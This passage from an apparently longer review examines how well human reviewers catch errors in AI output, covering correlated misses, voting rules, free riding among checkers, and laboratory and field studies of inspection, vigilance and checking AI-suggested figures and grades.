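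### Misses that coincide

Reviewers can work in separate rooms and still miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a model of this from research on software faults. Applied to two reviewers with miss rates *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>, it gives the share of errors that both miss as

*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> + covariance,

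where the covariance is positive if the errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. Say half the errors are easy, with a miss rate of 10%, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 90%. Each reviewer misses 50% overall. Two reviewers together miss 41% instead of 25%, and four miss 33% instead of 6.25%.

Programming experiments provide good evidence for this. Ghanem recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) repeated the test with programs written by AI agents. In a million trials, 27 of the AI-written programs never failed, but the others tended to fail together, including programs written by different agents in different programming languages.

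AI reviewers also seem to resemble one another more than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and found that comments from two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same thing 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people. Pairs of one AI and one person did not show this high overlap. These figures measure overlap in what reviewers raised, which is only indirect evidence about what they missed.

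Overlap limits what another reviewer of the same kind can add. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which three AI reviewers look for acceptable papers among 1,000 submissions, and each finds 30 that the other two miss. A fourth, interchangeable reviewer can be expected to add at most 30, because adding reviewers can't increase the number that each finds alone. But if the reviewers tend to pick the same papers, at least 150 acceptable ones remain unfound.

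In the extreme case, a second check adds nothing. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue whose two verification paths imported the same definitions of status codes. The paths could never disagree about what a code meant, even when the shared definition was wrong. The errors were found only because the results seemed thin and someone checked the catalogue's own description of its codes.

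THERP, a standard method for assessing nuclear plants, quantifies this kind of dependence. If someone would fail with probability *m* alone, their probability of failing after an earlier failure is (1 + 6*m*)/7 under "moderate" dependence and (1 + *m*)/2 under "high" dependence. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) explains a related rule, which treats a second checker as at least moderately dependent and a third or fourth as at least highly dependent. If four checkers would each miss half the errors alone, these minimum levels imply that all four miss 0.5 × 0.57 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 16%, of the errors, compared with 6.25% if they were independent.

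The 16% is only a rough guide. The rule is meant for checkers who watch an operator work, and analysts may depart from it for a good reason. The weights in the equations also never had a documented basis, as Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*. The equations give "high" dependence a weight of 50%. Yang and Park's own estimates, for eight pairs of actions by student operators in a simulator, ranged from 20% to 100%, but each rested on only one or two cases in which both actions failed.

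Whaley and Kelly trace dependence to a mistaken understanding that persists from one action to the next. A whole organisation can share the mistake, so a different crew does not guarantee a fresh view. New information can break the dependence if it is enough to change someone's mind. On this account, a second reviewer who opens the source documents is more useful than one who rereads the same draft.

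A reviewer may also be especially likely to miss the kinds of errors the AI system makes. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. Someone who misses 45% of the AI's errors but only 30% of seeded errors (known errors placed among the outputs as a test) has a ratio of 1.5. The seeded test alone would understate how often that person misses the AI's errors.

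### Combining the verdicts

When several people judge the same output, some rule has to turn their verdicts into one. Under majority voting with three reviewers, an error escapes if at least two of them miss it. If each has miss rate *m* and they miss independently, the majority misses

3*m*<sup>2</sup> − 2*m*<sup>3</sup>.

If a single flag is enough to reject an output, the miss rate is *m*<sup>3</sup>.

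| Each reviewer's miss rate | Majority of three | Any flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 21.6% |

When each reviewer misses more than half the errors, majority voting raises the share missed, and a larger panel raises it further. If seven reviewers each miss 60% of errors, their majority vote misses 71%. Epping and colleagues use the same algebra to explain why voting could not help the students who missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

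This is consistent with the best-known result on voting, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. As *Crowdsourcing Paper Screening in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2017) states it, if each person is more likely than not to be right and the votes are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching certainty. *More, better or different?* (2024) calls the theorem's conditions quite strict, since everyone must also be equally competent. For the theorem to apply to catching errors, each reviewer must be more likely than not to flag a wrong output, which being right on most outputs does not guarantee. A reviewer with a 60% miss rate and a 4% false alarm rate is right about 93% of the time when 5% of outputs are wrong, yet a majority of such reviewers will pass most of the errors.

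Accepting a flag from any one reviewer avoids this problem but raises many more false alarms. Suppose three reviewers work independently, each with the same error rates as the reviewer who missed 20 of 50 errors and raised 38 false alarms in the batch of 1,000 outputs. A majority vote would miss about 18 errors and raise about 4 false alarms. Accepting any flag would miss about 3 errors and raise about 110 false alarms. The any-flag rule therefore raises roughly seven extra false alarms for each extra error it catches, so it is better than a majority vote if a miss does more than about seven times as much harm as a false alarm.

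Under the any-flag rule, the three reviewers together would miss 6.4% of errors. A single reviewer with the same sensitivity, but suspicious enough to raise as many false alarms as the three do, would miss 21%. The extra reviewers add information if their mistakes are independent. When reviewers overlap, the trade-off between missed errors and false alarms is worse. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) pooled comments from AI reviewers of computer architecture papers. Going from four reviewers to ten raised the average number of comments per paper from 38 to 94, and false alarms from 9 to 29.

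Reviewing in sequence brings back the prevalence effect, because the first reviewer removes errors before the second one starts. Suppose two reviewers with a *d′* of 2 weigh misses and false alarms equally, and 10% of outputs are wrong. The first reviewer misses 54% of the errors. Fewer than 6% of the outputs that reviewer accepts are wrong, so the second reviewer's best criterion is higher, and the second reviewer misses 65% of the remaining errors. Together they miss 35% of all errors, compared with 29% if the second had kept the first one's criterion.

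*The Two-Inspector Problem* (1986) used a signal detection model to study such pairs in factories. Two inspectors did better than one, but the rule for combining their verdicts changed performance by only 5% to 10%. The gaps in the table are much larger, perhaps because the table holds each reviewer's miss rate fixed. The factory model first tuned each inspector's payoffs, which would let the inspectors' criteria offset much of the difference between rules.

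### Why a second reviewer may check nothing

All these calculations assume that people work as hard in company as they would alone. The effort model gives a reason to doubt it. The first reviewer stops when the share of outputs still wrong has fallen to *c*/(*kL*). If they repair the errors they found and pass on the whole batch, *c*/(*kL*) is the error prevalence that the second reviewer faces. With the same skill and stake, that person's best checking time is

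(1/*k*) ln[(*kL*/*c*) × *c*/(*kL*)] = (1/*k*) ln 1 = 0.

In the earlier example, the first reviewer spends 4.6 minutes on each output, which reduces the share of wrong outputs from 20% to 2%. The second reviewer then approves the outputs without reading them. If both review at the same time, they split the 4.6 minutes between them, and the share of wrong outputs still falls only to 2%.

Varian proves a general version of this result in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. When reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, the person with the most to gain relative to the burden of their effort does all the work, and adding identical people changes nothing. Reliability is the same or lower if people act in turn rather than at the same time. For example, suppose the first reviewer has a stake of 100 minutes and the second a stake of 60. If the first checked nothing, the second would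 check until 3.3% of outputs were wrong. The first therefore does best by checking nothing, and more errors remain than if the first had worked alone. Varian advises letting the person with less at stake go first, which would bring the figure back to 2% in this example.

This idleness harms the organisation only when reviewers bear just part of the loss from an escaped error. If they bear all of it, the first reviewer has already done all the worthwhile checking. If each bears a quarter, the first stops at 8% wrong instead of 2%, and the second has no reason to check further.

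Published models disagree about whether extra people merely fail to help or do harm. In *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005), each added monitor makes all the others less careful. The system still becomes safer if the effort a monitor needs to cut their own miss rate by another percentage point more than doubles each time that rate halves. In the effort model it exactly doubles, so the escape rate stays the same. If it rises more slowly, adding monitors leads to more failures.

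Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, found that a larger jury can likewise reach worse verdicts because each juror has less reason to pay attention. Spencer, Levine and Bag (2006), in *A note on: jury size and the free rider problem*, replied that this depends on all jurors behaving alike. If they settle into different roles, accuracy rises to a maximum at some jury size and then stays level.

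The same issue arises with security guards. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that posting more guards at nuclear sites could backfire through shared failures, shirking, and overcompensation (people taking more risks because they feel protected). A simulation of a generic security system in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of these three hypotheses.

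Hiding the first reviewer's verdict and corrections stops free riding only if each reviewer is also personally accountable, since a reviewer who knows that a colleague is checking the same outputs can still rely on that colleague. If both reviewers receive the uncorrected outputs and each answers for every error they miss, even one the other catches, each will spend the full 4.6 minutes. If their misses are independent, only 0.2% of outputs then go out wrong. Comparing their verdicts also shows which reviewer missed an error, unless both did. The second 4.6 minutes is worthwhile only if the organisation's loss from an escaped error exceeds about 256 minutes, well above the 100 assumed for the reviewer's loss.

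A colleague with different skills has a reason to check even without such arrangements. If the first reviewer cannot see 30% of errors, 8% of outputs are still wrong when that reviewer stops. A second reviewer who can see all of the remaining errors would do best to spend another 2.8 minutes on each output, which would cut the share of wrong outputs to 2%.

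## Laboratory studies of inspection and double checking

According to the models, reviewers should miss a larger share of errors when outputs are nearly always right. Psychologists have tested this and other predictions by having people look for letters, tools, cancerous cells, faults in circuit boards and coins in grass. Most of these tasks are much simpler than reviewing an AI's work. Anyone who can read can recognize a letter T, so the experiments reveal more about failures to look and notice than about gaps in knowledge.

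### Rare targets

In the best-known experiment on rare targets, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search cluttered displays somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers attributed the higher miss rate to people ending their searches too soon.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people who missed a rare target had often seen it, but only after pressing the wrong key out of habit. They had 20 young adults each search 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 everyday objects for a tool. Half of them could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next display. The table shows the share of tools that each group missed.

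| Displays containing a tool | No correction key | Correction key, first answers | Correction key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The results without the key fit the pattern of a shift in criterion. As tools became rarer, the false alarm rate fell from 0.70% to 0.22% and then to 0.06%, and *d′*, calculated from the group averages, stayed at about 3.7. Yet many of the misses were slips, because people with the key corrected many of their own misses without any hint that they had made a mistake. A record of verdicts can therefore fit the signal detection model almost perfectly even when something other than a shift in criterion caused many of the misses.

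Fleck and Mitroff conclude that rarity does not affect the error rate when people can correct their answers, but their data are too limited to show this. Among people who could correct their answers, misses still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, and a real effect could easily go undetected with only ten people seeing 20 rare targets each. Slips are most likely when verdicts are quick, and these people took less than three seconds per display on average. Someone approving an agent's actions one after another might work at that pace, but someone reading a long report would not.

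Radiologists also seem to miss more cancers when cancer is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 breast-imaging specialists over nine months. Still, only about 1% of the scans the specialists read showed cancer. Six of the specialists later read all 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

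A shift in criterion explains only part of this gap. False alarms were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. If the specialists had been equally good at telling scans with cancer from scans without it in both places, a criterion strict enough to miss 30% of cancers would have cut false alarms to about 10%. Scans may have been harder to read in the clinic, or the difference may be partly chance, since there were only 50 cancer-free scans. Evans and colleagues could not vary prevalence alone, because specialists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

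An earlier laboratory study by Gur and colleagues (2003) found that prevalence had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. However, its measure of accuracy summarises performance across all possible criteria, so it cannot detect a shift between them. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had moved with prevalence, as would be expected if their criterion had shifted. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the prevalence effect in US airport screeners and in drivers watching for road hazards.

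In their blood cell study, Epping and colleagues tested whether a group vote could correct the bias. They reanalysed two experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. In one, 39 students saw blocks of images in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. In the other, 57 students saw some balanced blocks and then a long run in which either 10% or 90% were cancerous. The students knew the percentage before each block and received no feedback after the practice rounds.

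In both experiments, students missed a larger share of cancerous cells when these were rarer, and the share reached the 51.1% mentioned earlier when prevalence was 10%. Epping and colleagues then randomly drew one, three, five or seven verdicts on each image and took the majority. Larger groups missed fewer cancerous cells at every prevalence except 10%, where they missed more. At 90% prevalence, larger groups raised more false alarms.

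This matches the voting formula, under which seven independent people who each miss 51.1% would together miss 52.4%. The increase is small, but an organisation that paid for seven verdicts would get no fewer misses than from one. The students had little training and no stake in the patients' health. Specialists with a higher *d′* might each miss fewer than half at the same prevalence, in which case voting would reduce their misses.

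A particular kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The gap may be partly because players had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. A reviewer who regularly catches wrong dates in AI summaries might likewise overlook a rare invented quotation.

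Rarity does not always lead to more misses. Riggs, Cornes and colleagues (2017), in *The importance of search strategy for finding targets in open terrain*, had 15 people search a 75-square-metre plot of grass for 5, 15 or 25 coins. On average they found 76%, 84% and 80% respectively, and spent just under four minutes on each search. Every plot contained coins, though, so nobody had reason to expect a search to find nothing.

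People may even become quicker to object when errors become rare. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) contrasts the low-prevalence effect with one in which people start counting more things as targets once clear examples become rare, and examines the role of feedback. This second effect seems more likely when errors are a matter of degree, such as a misleading tone, than when they are clear-cut, such as a figure that doesn't match its source.

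### Time, load and long sessions

The effort model predicts that reviewers will miss more errors if an output doubles in length, unless they spend twice as long on it. In *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024), online workers searched for a T among Ls in displays of 18 or 36 letters, with no time limit. In the harder of the two experiments, they missed about 38% of the Ts in the smaller displays and, as implied by the overall miss rate of 44%, about 49% in the larger ones.

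People spent longer on the larger displays, but not long enough to make up for the extra letters. In the effort model, doubling the time would have kept the miss rate at 38%, and spending no extra time would have raised it to 62%. The researchers excluded 10 of the 31 participants for performing very poorly, so the miss rates for all participants would have been higher.

Crowding also raised the miss rate. In the easier experiment, people missed 31% of the Ts in tight clusters of letters and 22% of those standing apart, although they took no longer to find the clustered ones. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that viewers sometimes move their eyes on before they have properly processed everything near the point of focus. A reviewer could miss a wrong number in a dense table in the same way, while looking straight at that part of the page.

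*The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors* (Sokolovskaya et al., 2015) reports a more realistic test of reading speed, in which five radiologists read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The share of scans with a major miss rose from 10% to about 27%, close to the rise from 10% to 32% in the earlier example of a doubled load. The comparison is loose because the radiologists' figures are per scan rather than per abnormality, and there were only 60 readings at each speed.

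Forcing people to slow down does not necessarily reduce misses of rare targets. It was one of seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, and it did not help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that watching the clock may have become a second task, that people may have waited before starting to search, or that the delay may have been too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". A reviewer who has to keep a page open for a minute could likewise let the minute pass without reading.

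More time also helps less when people overlook what is in front of them. In their first experiment on the grass plot, Riggs and colleagues analysed the searches of 28 people who looked alone for 25 coins. Most walked up and down in lanes, and they found coins at a steady rate throughout the search. This fits systematic search better than random search, in which the rate should fall over time. Yet they searched for an average of seven and a half minutes and found only 45% of the coins.

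These people seem to have made one fairly complete pass and overlooked half of the coins they walked by, unlike the ideal searcher in the systematic model. They would probably have found many more coins on a second pass, but most did not think they needed one. On average, they rated their confidence that they had found every coin at 6.9 out of 10.

Attention can also fade during a long session. Mackworth (1948) studied this for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know how long radar operators could keep watch. People watched a pointer step around a blank clock face once a second and reported the occasional double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter after that.

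The clock test resembles watching an agent's activity as it happens, because the watcher cannot pause the pointer or go back. People who review finished outputs can usually set their own pace and take breaks, so the decline may be much smaller. In a study of circuit board inspection, people who worked alone for about 90 minutes with short breaks found 80% of the defects overall, and 85% of five defects near the end that the researchers analysed separately.

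### Checking after a reliable machine

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) mainly tested how people check boards that a machine has already inspected. An older aviation experiment showed that people can be bad at monitoring a machine that usually works.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system failed to deal with a fault. Those whose system had constant reliability caught about a third of its failures, while those whose system switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about four-fifths. Volunteers with no other task caught nearly all the failures, even when the system's reliability was constant.

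In the effort model, people check less when they have other work because each minute of checking is harder to spare. A developer who approves an agent's actions while writing other code is in a similar position to the volunteers. The difference between steady and changing reliability suggests that people also need a reason to keep checking, and a system with constant reliability does not give them one. Gauge readings are much easier to judge than code, though, so a code reviewer with no other work might still fall far short of a perfect score.

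In the circuit board study, students searched 320 images for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small window that the students moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board a student had examined. Some students worked alone. Others had to correct the mistakes of a robot that seemed to have inspected the boards and marked the defects, but the robot's inspection was staged. Every defect on the first 240 boards was marked, but five on the last 80 were not.

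Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone, which gives miss rates of 34% and 15%. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each image and took about the same time, roughly 19 seconds per board at first and 11 seconds later, so neither an incomplete search nor early stopping can easily explain the difference. Both groups also said they had made a great effort and felt responsible for the task.

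Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who followed the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated aid opened the information that showed the aid was wrong, failed to notice the mistake, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. A log showing that a reviewer of AI output opened every source is therefore weak evidence that they took in what the sources said.

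The researchers interpret the result as social loafing, which means making less effort in a team than alone. The rarity of unmarked defects is another possible cause. Students who worked alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 boards, while those paired with the robot had no unmarked defects to find on the first 240 boards and five on the last 80. The prevalence effect could therefore have raised their miss rate even if they had not thought of the robot as a colleague. People who check the work of a good AI system also share the task and have few errors to find.

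The evidence is also fairly weak. Only 42 students took part, and the difference in defects found is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The students had signed up for either a study about robots or a study about visual inspection, so the two groups may have differed from the start. In an earlier experiment, people filled gift bags alone, alongside a robot or alongside another person. It found no drop in performance, although people working with the robot tended to report less effort.

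### Checking with an earlier answer in view

Lyberg describes a 1967 evaluation of dependent verification in the Swedish census of 1965. Three especially skilled coders independently recoded a sample of forms that clerks had already checked. The evaluators generally took the majority code as correct and compared it with the codes from before and after the clerks' check.

One question, how each person was related to the head of the household, was easy to code. About 1.6% of these codes were wrong, and checking reduced the errors in one sample from 19 to 9. Industry was much harder to code. Before checking, 14.6% of the industry codes were wrong, and checking reduced the errors from 80 to 53. The number of errors left after checking was therefore 47% of the original number for the easy question and 66% for the hard one.

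The difficulty of the industry codes evidently mattered more than the rarity of errors. Rarity alone would have led to more misses on the easy question, where errors were less common. A reviewer of AI outputs may likewise do worse on a difficult legal question that the AI often gets wrong than on simple data entry that it almost always gets right.

These percentages probably make the checkers look worse than they were. Some of the supposed errors were codes that one of the three skilled coders had also chosen, so the right answer was debatable. A checker who corrected one code but made another wrong would also appear to have achieved nothing. The evaluation had no comparable group that checked without seeing the first code, so it cannot show how many errors the checkers missed because they had seen it.

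*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) reports similar results from later experiments. Coders who checked existing codes missed at least half of the errors. People who checked address lists for surveys did better, adding 81% of the missing housing units. One likely reason is that someone checking a list can see an unlisted house in the street, whereas nothing outside the form draws attention to a wrong industry code. Reviewers may find omissions from AI outputs more easily if they start from the source material and look for each item in the output.

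Coders who work independently still make some of the same mistakes. Lyberg cites a series of tests in which an expert judged the occupation code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of the cases where independent coders had agreed on it. These rates are far below the error rates that usually remain after dependent verification, but they rely on the judgment of only one expert.

### A second look and a second person

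Wolfe and colleagues measured how often people miss the same target twice by showing them each display of Ts and Ls two times, mixed in among hundreds of others. In the harder experiment, with 18 letters, people missed 41% of the Ts the first time and 36% the second. They missed 20% both times, compared with the 15% expected if the misses had been independent, so most of the misses were random lapses that another look could correct.

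Here the same person looked twice, so any personal blind spots applied to both looks. Two different people might miss fewer of the same targets. But every T was easy to recognise once found, so the task left out errors that a reviewer cannot recognise.

Misses coincide more when the target is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment that also repeated its displays, some of which contained one conspicuous target and one faint one. People missed the same target both times almost twice as often as chance would predict (12.8% of displays instead of 6.8%), especially when the target was faint. This supports the model in which errors vary in difficulty. On that model, a second reader helps most with errors that anyone could have caught, such as a wrong total, and least with subtle ones.

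Adding a second checker may also reduce each person's effort. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people monitored an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner who monitored it too. Those who had a partner and expected to be evaluated only as a team cross-checked the system less often and found 25% fewer of its failures than those working alone.

This is better evidence of free riding than the circuit board study because the partner did not remove any failures before the other person looked, so rarer failures cannot explain the drop. The paper's subtitle, "Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, if Everyone Turns a Blind Eye", describes the consequence for teams. Code reviewers have a similar reason to relax when they know that two approvals are required and that nobody will ask which of them missed a bug.

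Checking in sequence also makes errors rarer for the second checker. Cymek and Manzey (2022) studied pairs who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers learned from experience that the first person made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. Cymek and Manzey explain that the second checkers could see how well the first person had done and that their own effort added little to the result.

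The effort model also predicts that the second reviewer will check less, but its simplest version predicts no checking at all from the start. Participants in this experiment reduced their checking gradually, which suggests that they had to learn how rare the remaining errors were. A new reviewer of an AI system might therefore be careful for the first few weeks and less careful later, and a test during those weeks would underestimate the eventual miss rate.

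Having two people search together may not help with rare targets either. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 as another of their seven changes, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that it did not improve detection. If both people know that targets are rare, both are likely to adopt a strict criterion, and their agreement can then make a wrong "absent" look more certain than it is.

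### Dividing the search

Experiments on dividing a search between people have mostly measured speed. *Labor division in collaborative visual search* (Wahn and Schmitz, 2022) reviews 15 articles in which people looked for a target together. They typically searched computer screens, half of which contained a target. When pairs could communicate, they often split the screen between them without being asked. In one experiment, pairs who could see where their partner was looking took about half as long as individuals.

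These gains do not show that dividing the work reduces misses. Accuracy in most of the studies was above 90% whether people worked alone or together, which left little room for improvement. In one of the reviewed experiments, however, Malcolmson and colleagues found that pairs who could talk were more accurate, with a higher *d′*, than pairs who searched the same displays separately. Most of the talking pairs said they had divided the area. But keeping track of a partner takes attention away from the search.

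Riggs and colleagues compared the two ways of working more directly. They tested 17 pairs as well as people searching for coins alone, and let the pairs organise themselves as they liked. The pairs found 68% of the coins on average, close to the 70% that two independent searchers would find together if each found 45%. In five pairs, both people mostly searched the whole plot independently, while the other 12 pairs mostly split it. The independent pairs found significantly more coins, though the pairs who split the plot still did better than individuals and took less time.

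Riggs and colleagues conclude that independent searching is better, but their way of classifying the pairs favours that result. They classified each pair by whether its members had found mostly the same coins or mostly different ones. If two people each search the whole plot independently, each must find over two-thirds of the coins for the coins they both found to outnumber those found by just one of them. A less accurate pair would therefore tend to look as though it had split the plot even if it had not. Recordings of one member's route in each pair broadly supported the classification, but one group had five pairs, so a few misclassified pairs could change the result.

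Even a fair comparison would depend on effort, because pairs who split the plot may have spent less time searching. Ability also varied widely, with people searching alone finding from 12% to 80% of the coins. If a poor searcher covers half the plot alone, nobody else will find the coins they miss, and their partner may not notice the problem because good and poor searchers walked similar paths.

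Dividing the work by type of target has better support. *Search for two categories of target produces fewer fixations to target-color items* (Menneer, Stroud and colleagues, 2012) reports that people who search X-ray images for metal weapons and homemade bombs at the same time do worse than people who search for each separately. This favours the specialised reviews that Parnas and Weiss proposed. For an AI-written report, one person could check the figures against their sources while another checks the quotations. But the experiments used separate objects in single images, so they did not test whether people who divide a document miss contradictions between its parts.

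## Randomised experiments on checking labels, grades and predictions from AI

People checking an AI's output see a suggested answer before they start, unlike participants in most laboratory search tasks. Recent experiments have tested what people do with short suggested answers, such as a figure, a mark or a percentage, when the researchers know which ones are wrong.

Errors were far more common in these experiments than in the output of a good AI system. In some of them, each participant judged a single output, which was always wrong. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare (the prevalence effect), so miss rates would probably be higher in everyday review. The differences between groups are therefore more informative than the miss rates themselves.

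### The effort of flagging an error

In their emissions test, Beck and colleagues had each worker check ten figures. They varied three features of the task and assigned workers at random to the eight combinations. Half the workers had to type the right value whenever they marked a figure incorrect, while the rest only had to mark it. The first three figures were all correct for half the workers and all wrong for the other half. Half were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95. All the workers then checked the same seven figures, four of them wrong, and only these seven counted towards the results.

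Workers who had to type corrections flagged fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Signal detection theory predicts this because typing adds effort to every flag, right or wrong. Suppose a reviewer with a *d′* of 2 sees equal numbers of wrong and correct outputs and considers misses and false alarms equally bad. If the effort of each flag is also a fifth as bad as a missed error, the best criterion for flagging becomes stricter. The miss rate rises from 16% to 21%, and the false alarm rate falls from 16% to 11%.

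Workers were slightly more accurate overall when they had to type corrections (68% compared with 66%), although a regression that adjusted for their characteristics found no difference. Since four of the seven figures were wrong, a two-point gain despite a higher miss rate means that the false alarm rate fell by about five points or more, and by more than the miss rate rose. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would have seen no reason to drop the requirement, even though workers missed more errors under it.

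Typing may also have prevented some false alarms directly, because workers who looked for the right value would sometimes have found that the one on the screen was correct.

Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid the extra work as weak. They suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct the flagged ones, so that flagging a figure creates no extra work for the judges, but they did not test this. They also ask whether loan officers behave similarly when they must document every time they reject an AI's recommendation. Documenting a rejection would take longer than typing a number, so the effect could be larger.

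The type of error made a much bigger difference. Workers missed 18% of the figures with muddled digits, about 23% of those from the wrong year or row, and 69% of those that broke the rules printed on the screen. The overall miss rate was about a third if the four wrong figures that counted were one each with a wrong year, a wrong row, muddled digits and a broken rule.

Even more people misjudged one correct figure, from a BlackBerry report. Only 21% accepted it, because workers had to know the difference between two ways of measuring emissions from purchased electricity to see that it was correct. Workers spent an average of 55 seconds on a screen whether they judged it correctly or not, so many of these mistakes probably came from a lack of understanding rather than haste.

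### Trust in AI and the name on the answer

A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers with less favourable views flagged more figures. They missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms, and were more accurate overall.

The suspicious reviewers may have been more accurate because they flagged more figures, rather than because they were better at telling wrong figures from correct ones. Flagging more figures can raise accuracy by itself when more than half of them are wrong, as in this test. If suspicion raised both the share of errors caught and the false alarm rate by five percentage points, accuracy would rise by 0.7 points here. In a system that is wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by 4.5 points, although suspicious reviewers would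 still miss fewer errors.

Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so another trait of the sceptical workers, such as more care with numbers, may explain part of the difference. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI. An organisation that recruits online workers without asking about their attitudes to AI may therefore get reviewers inclined to accept the AI's suggestions.

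Workers handled the last seven figures in much the same way whether the supposed AI had been right or wrong on all of the first three. By contrast, the second checkers of chemical products gradually came to trust the first checkers. Three correct figures may be too few to build such trust, and the errors in four of the next seven would soon have undermined it.

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the stated source of a mark affects how carefully people check it. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A list beside the work showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw a version with four correct answers, where the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh, while the others saw a version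 with only one, where the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient.

Each teacher then entered the mark they thought the work deserved. The researchers measured the fairness gap, which is how far the teacher's mark was above or below the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| | Average gap, mark from a colleague | Average gap, mark from an AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
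|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh mark | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Lenient mark | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh marks, the AI label widened the fairness gap by 22% after adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, or by 14% in the raw averages. The fairness gap does not measure the miss rate, because a difference of 0.30 could mean either that 10 more teachers in every 100 left the 5 unchanged instead of raising it to 8, or that every teacher corrected the mark but by slightly less.

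The confidence interval for lenient marks includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when Goulas and colleagues analysed all the teachers together, the effect of the label differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. The teachers also ended up further from the fair mark when the 5 was lenient, whichever label it had. Reluctance to lower a student's mark may therefore have mattered as much as the label did.

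It is less clear why teachers deferred to the harsh AI. After entering their marks, they rated the grader's ability, fairness and other qualities. In Goulas and colleagues' statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But they also report that the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, which does not fit well with teachers deferring to it because they thought it more able. Because the ratings came after the marking, a teacher who had just left a mark alone might also have rated the grader highly to be consistent.

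### Stakes and accountability

Beck and colleagues' bonus had no meaningful effect on misses, false alarms or accuracy. In the effort model, a bonus should make people check for longer because they lose more from a mistake. But a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. The bonus also could not help with errors that workers did not know how to recognise. Earlier studies cited by Beck and colleagues found mixed results from paying online workers for good performance.

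Holding people accountable for their checks may work better than offering a small prize. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six online experiments with 1,370 people in total. Participants imagined being an employee checking something an AI had written against information they had already read. In the high-accountability version, they were responsible for checking it thoroughly and had to justify their decision to a manager. In the low-accountability version, they had to do only a basic check, and no manager would review it.

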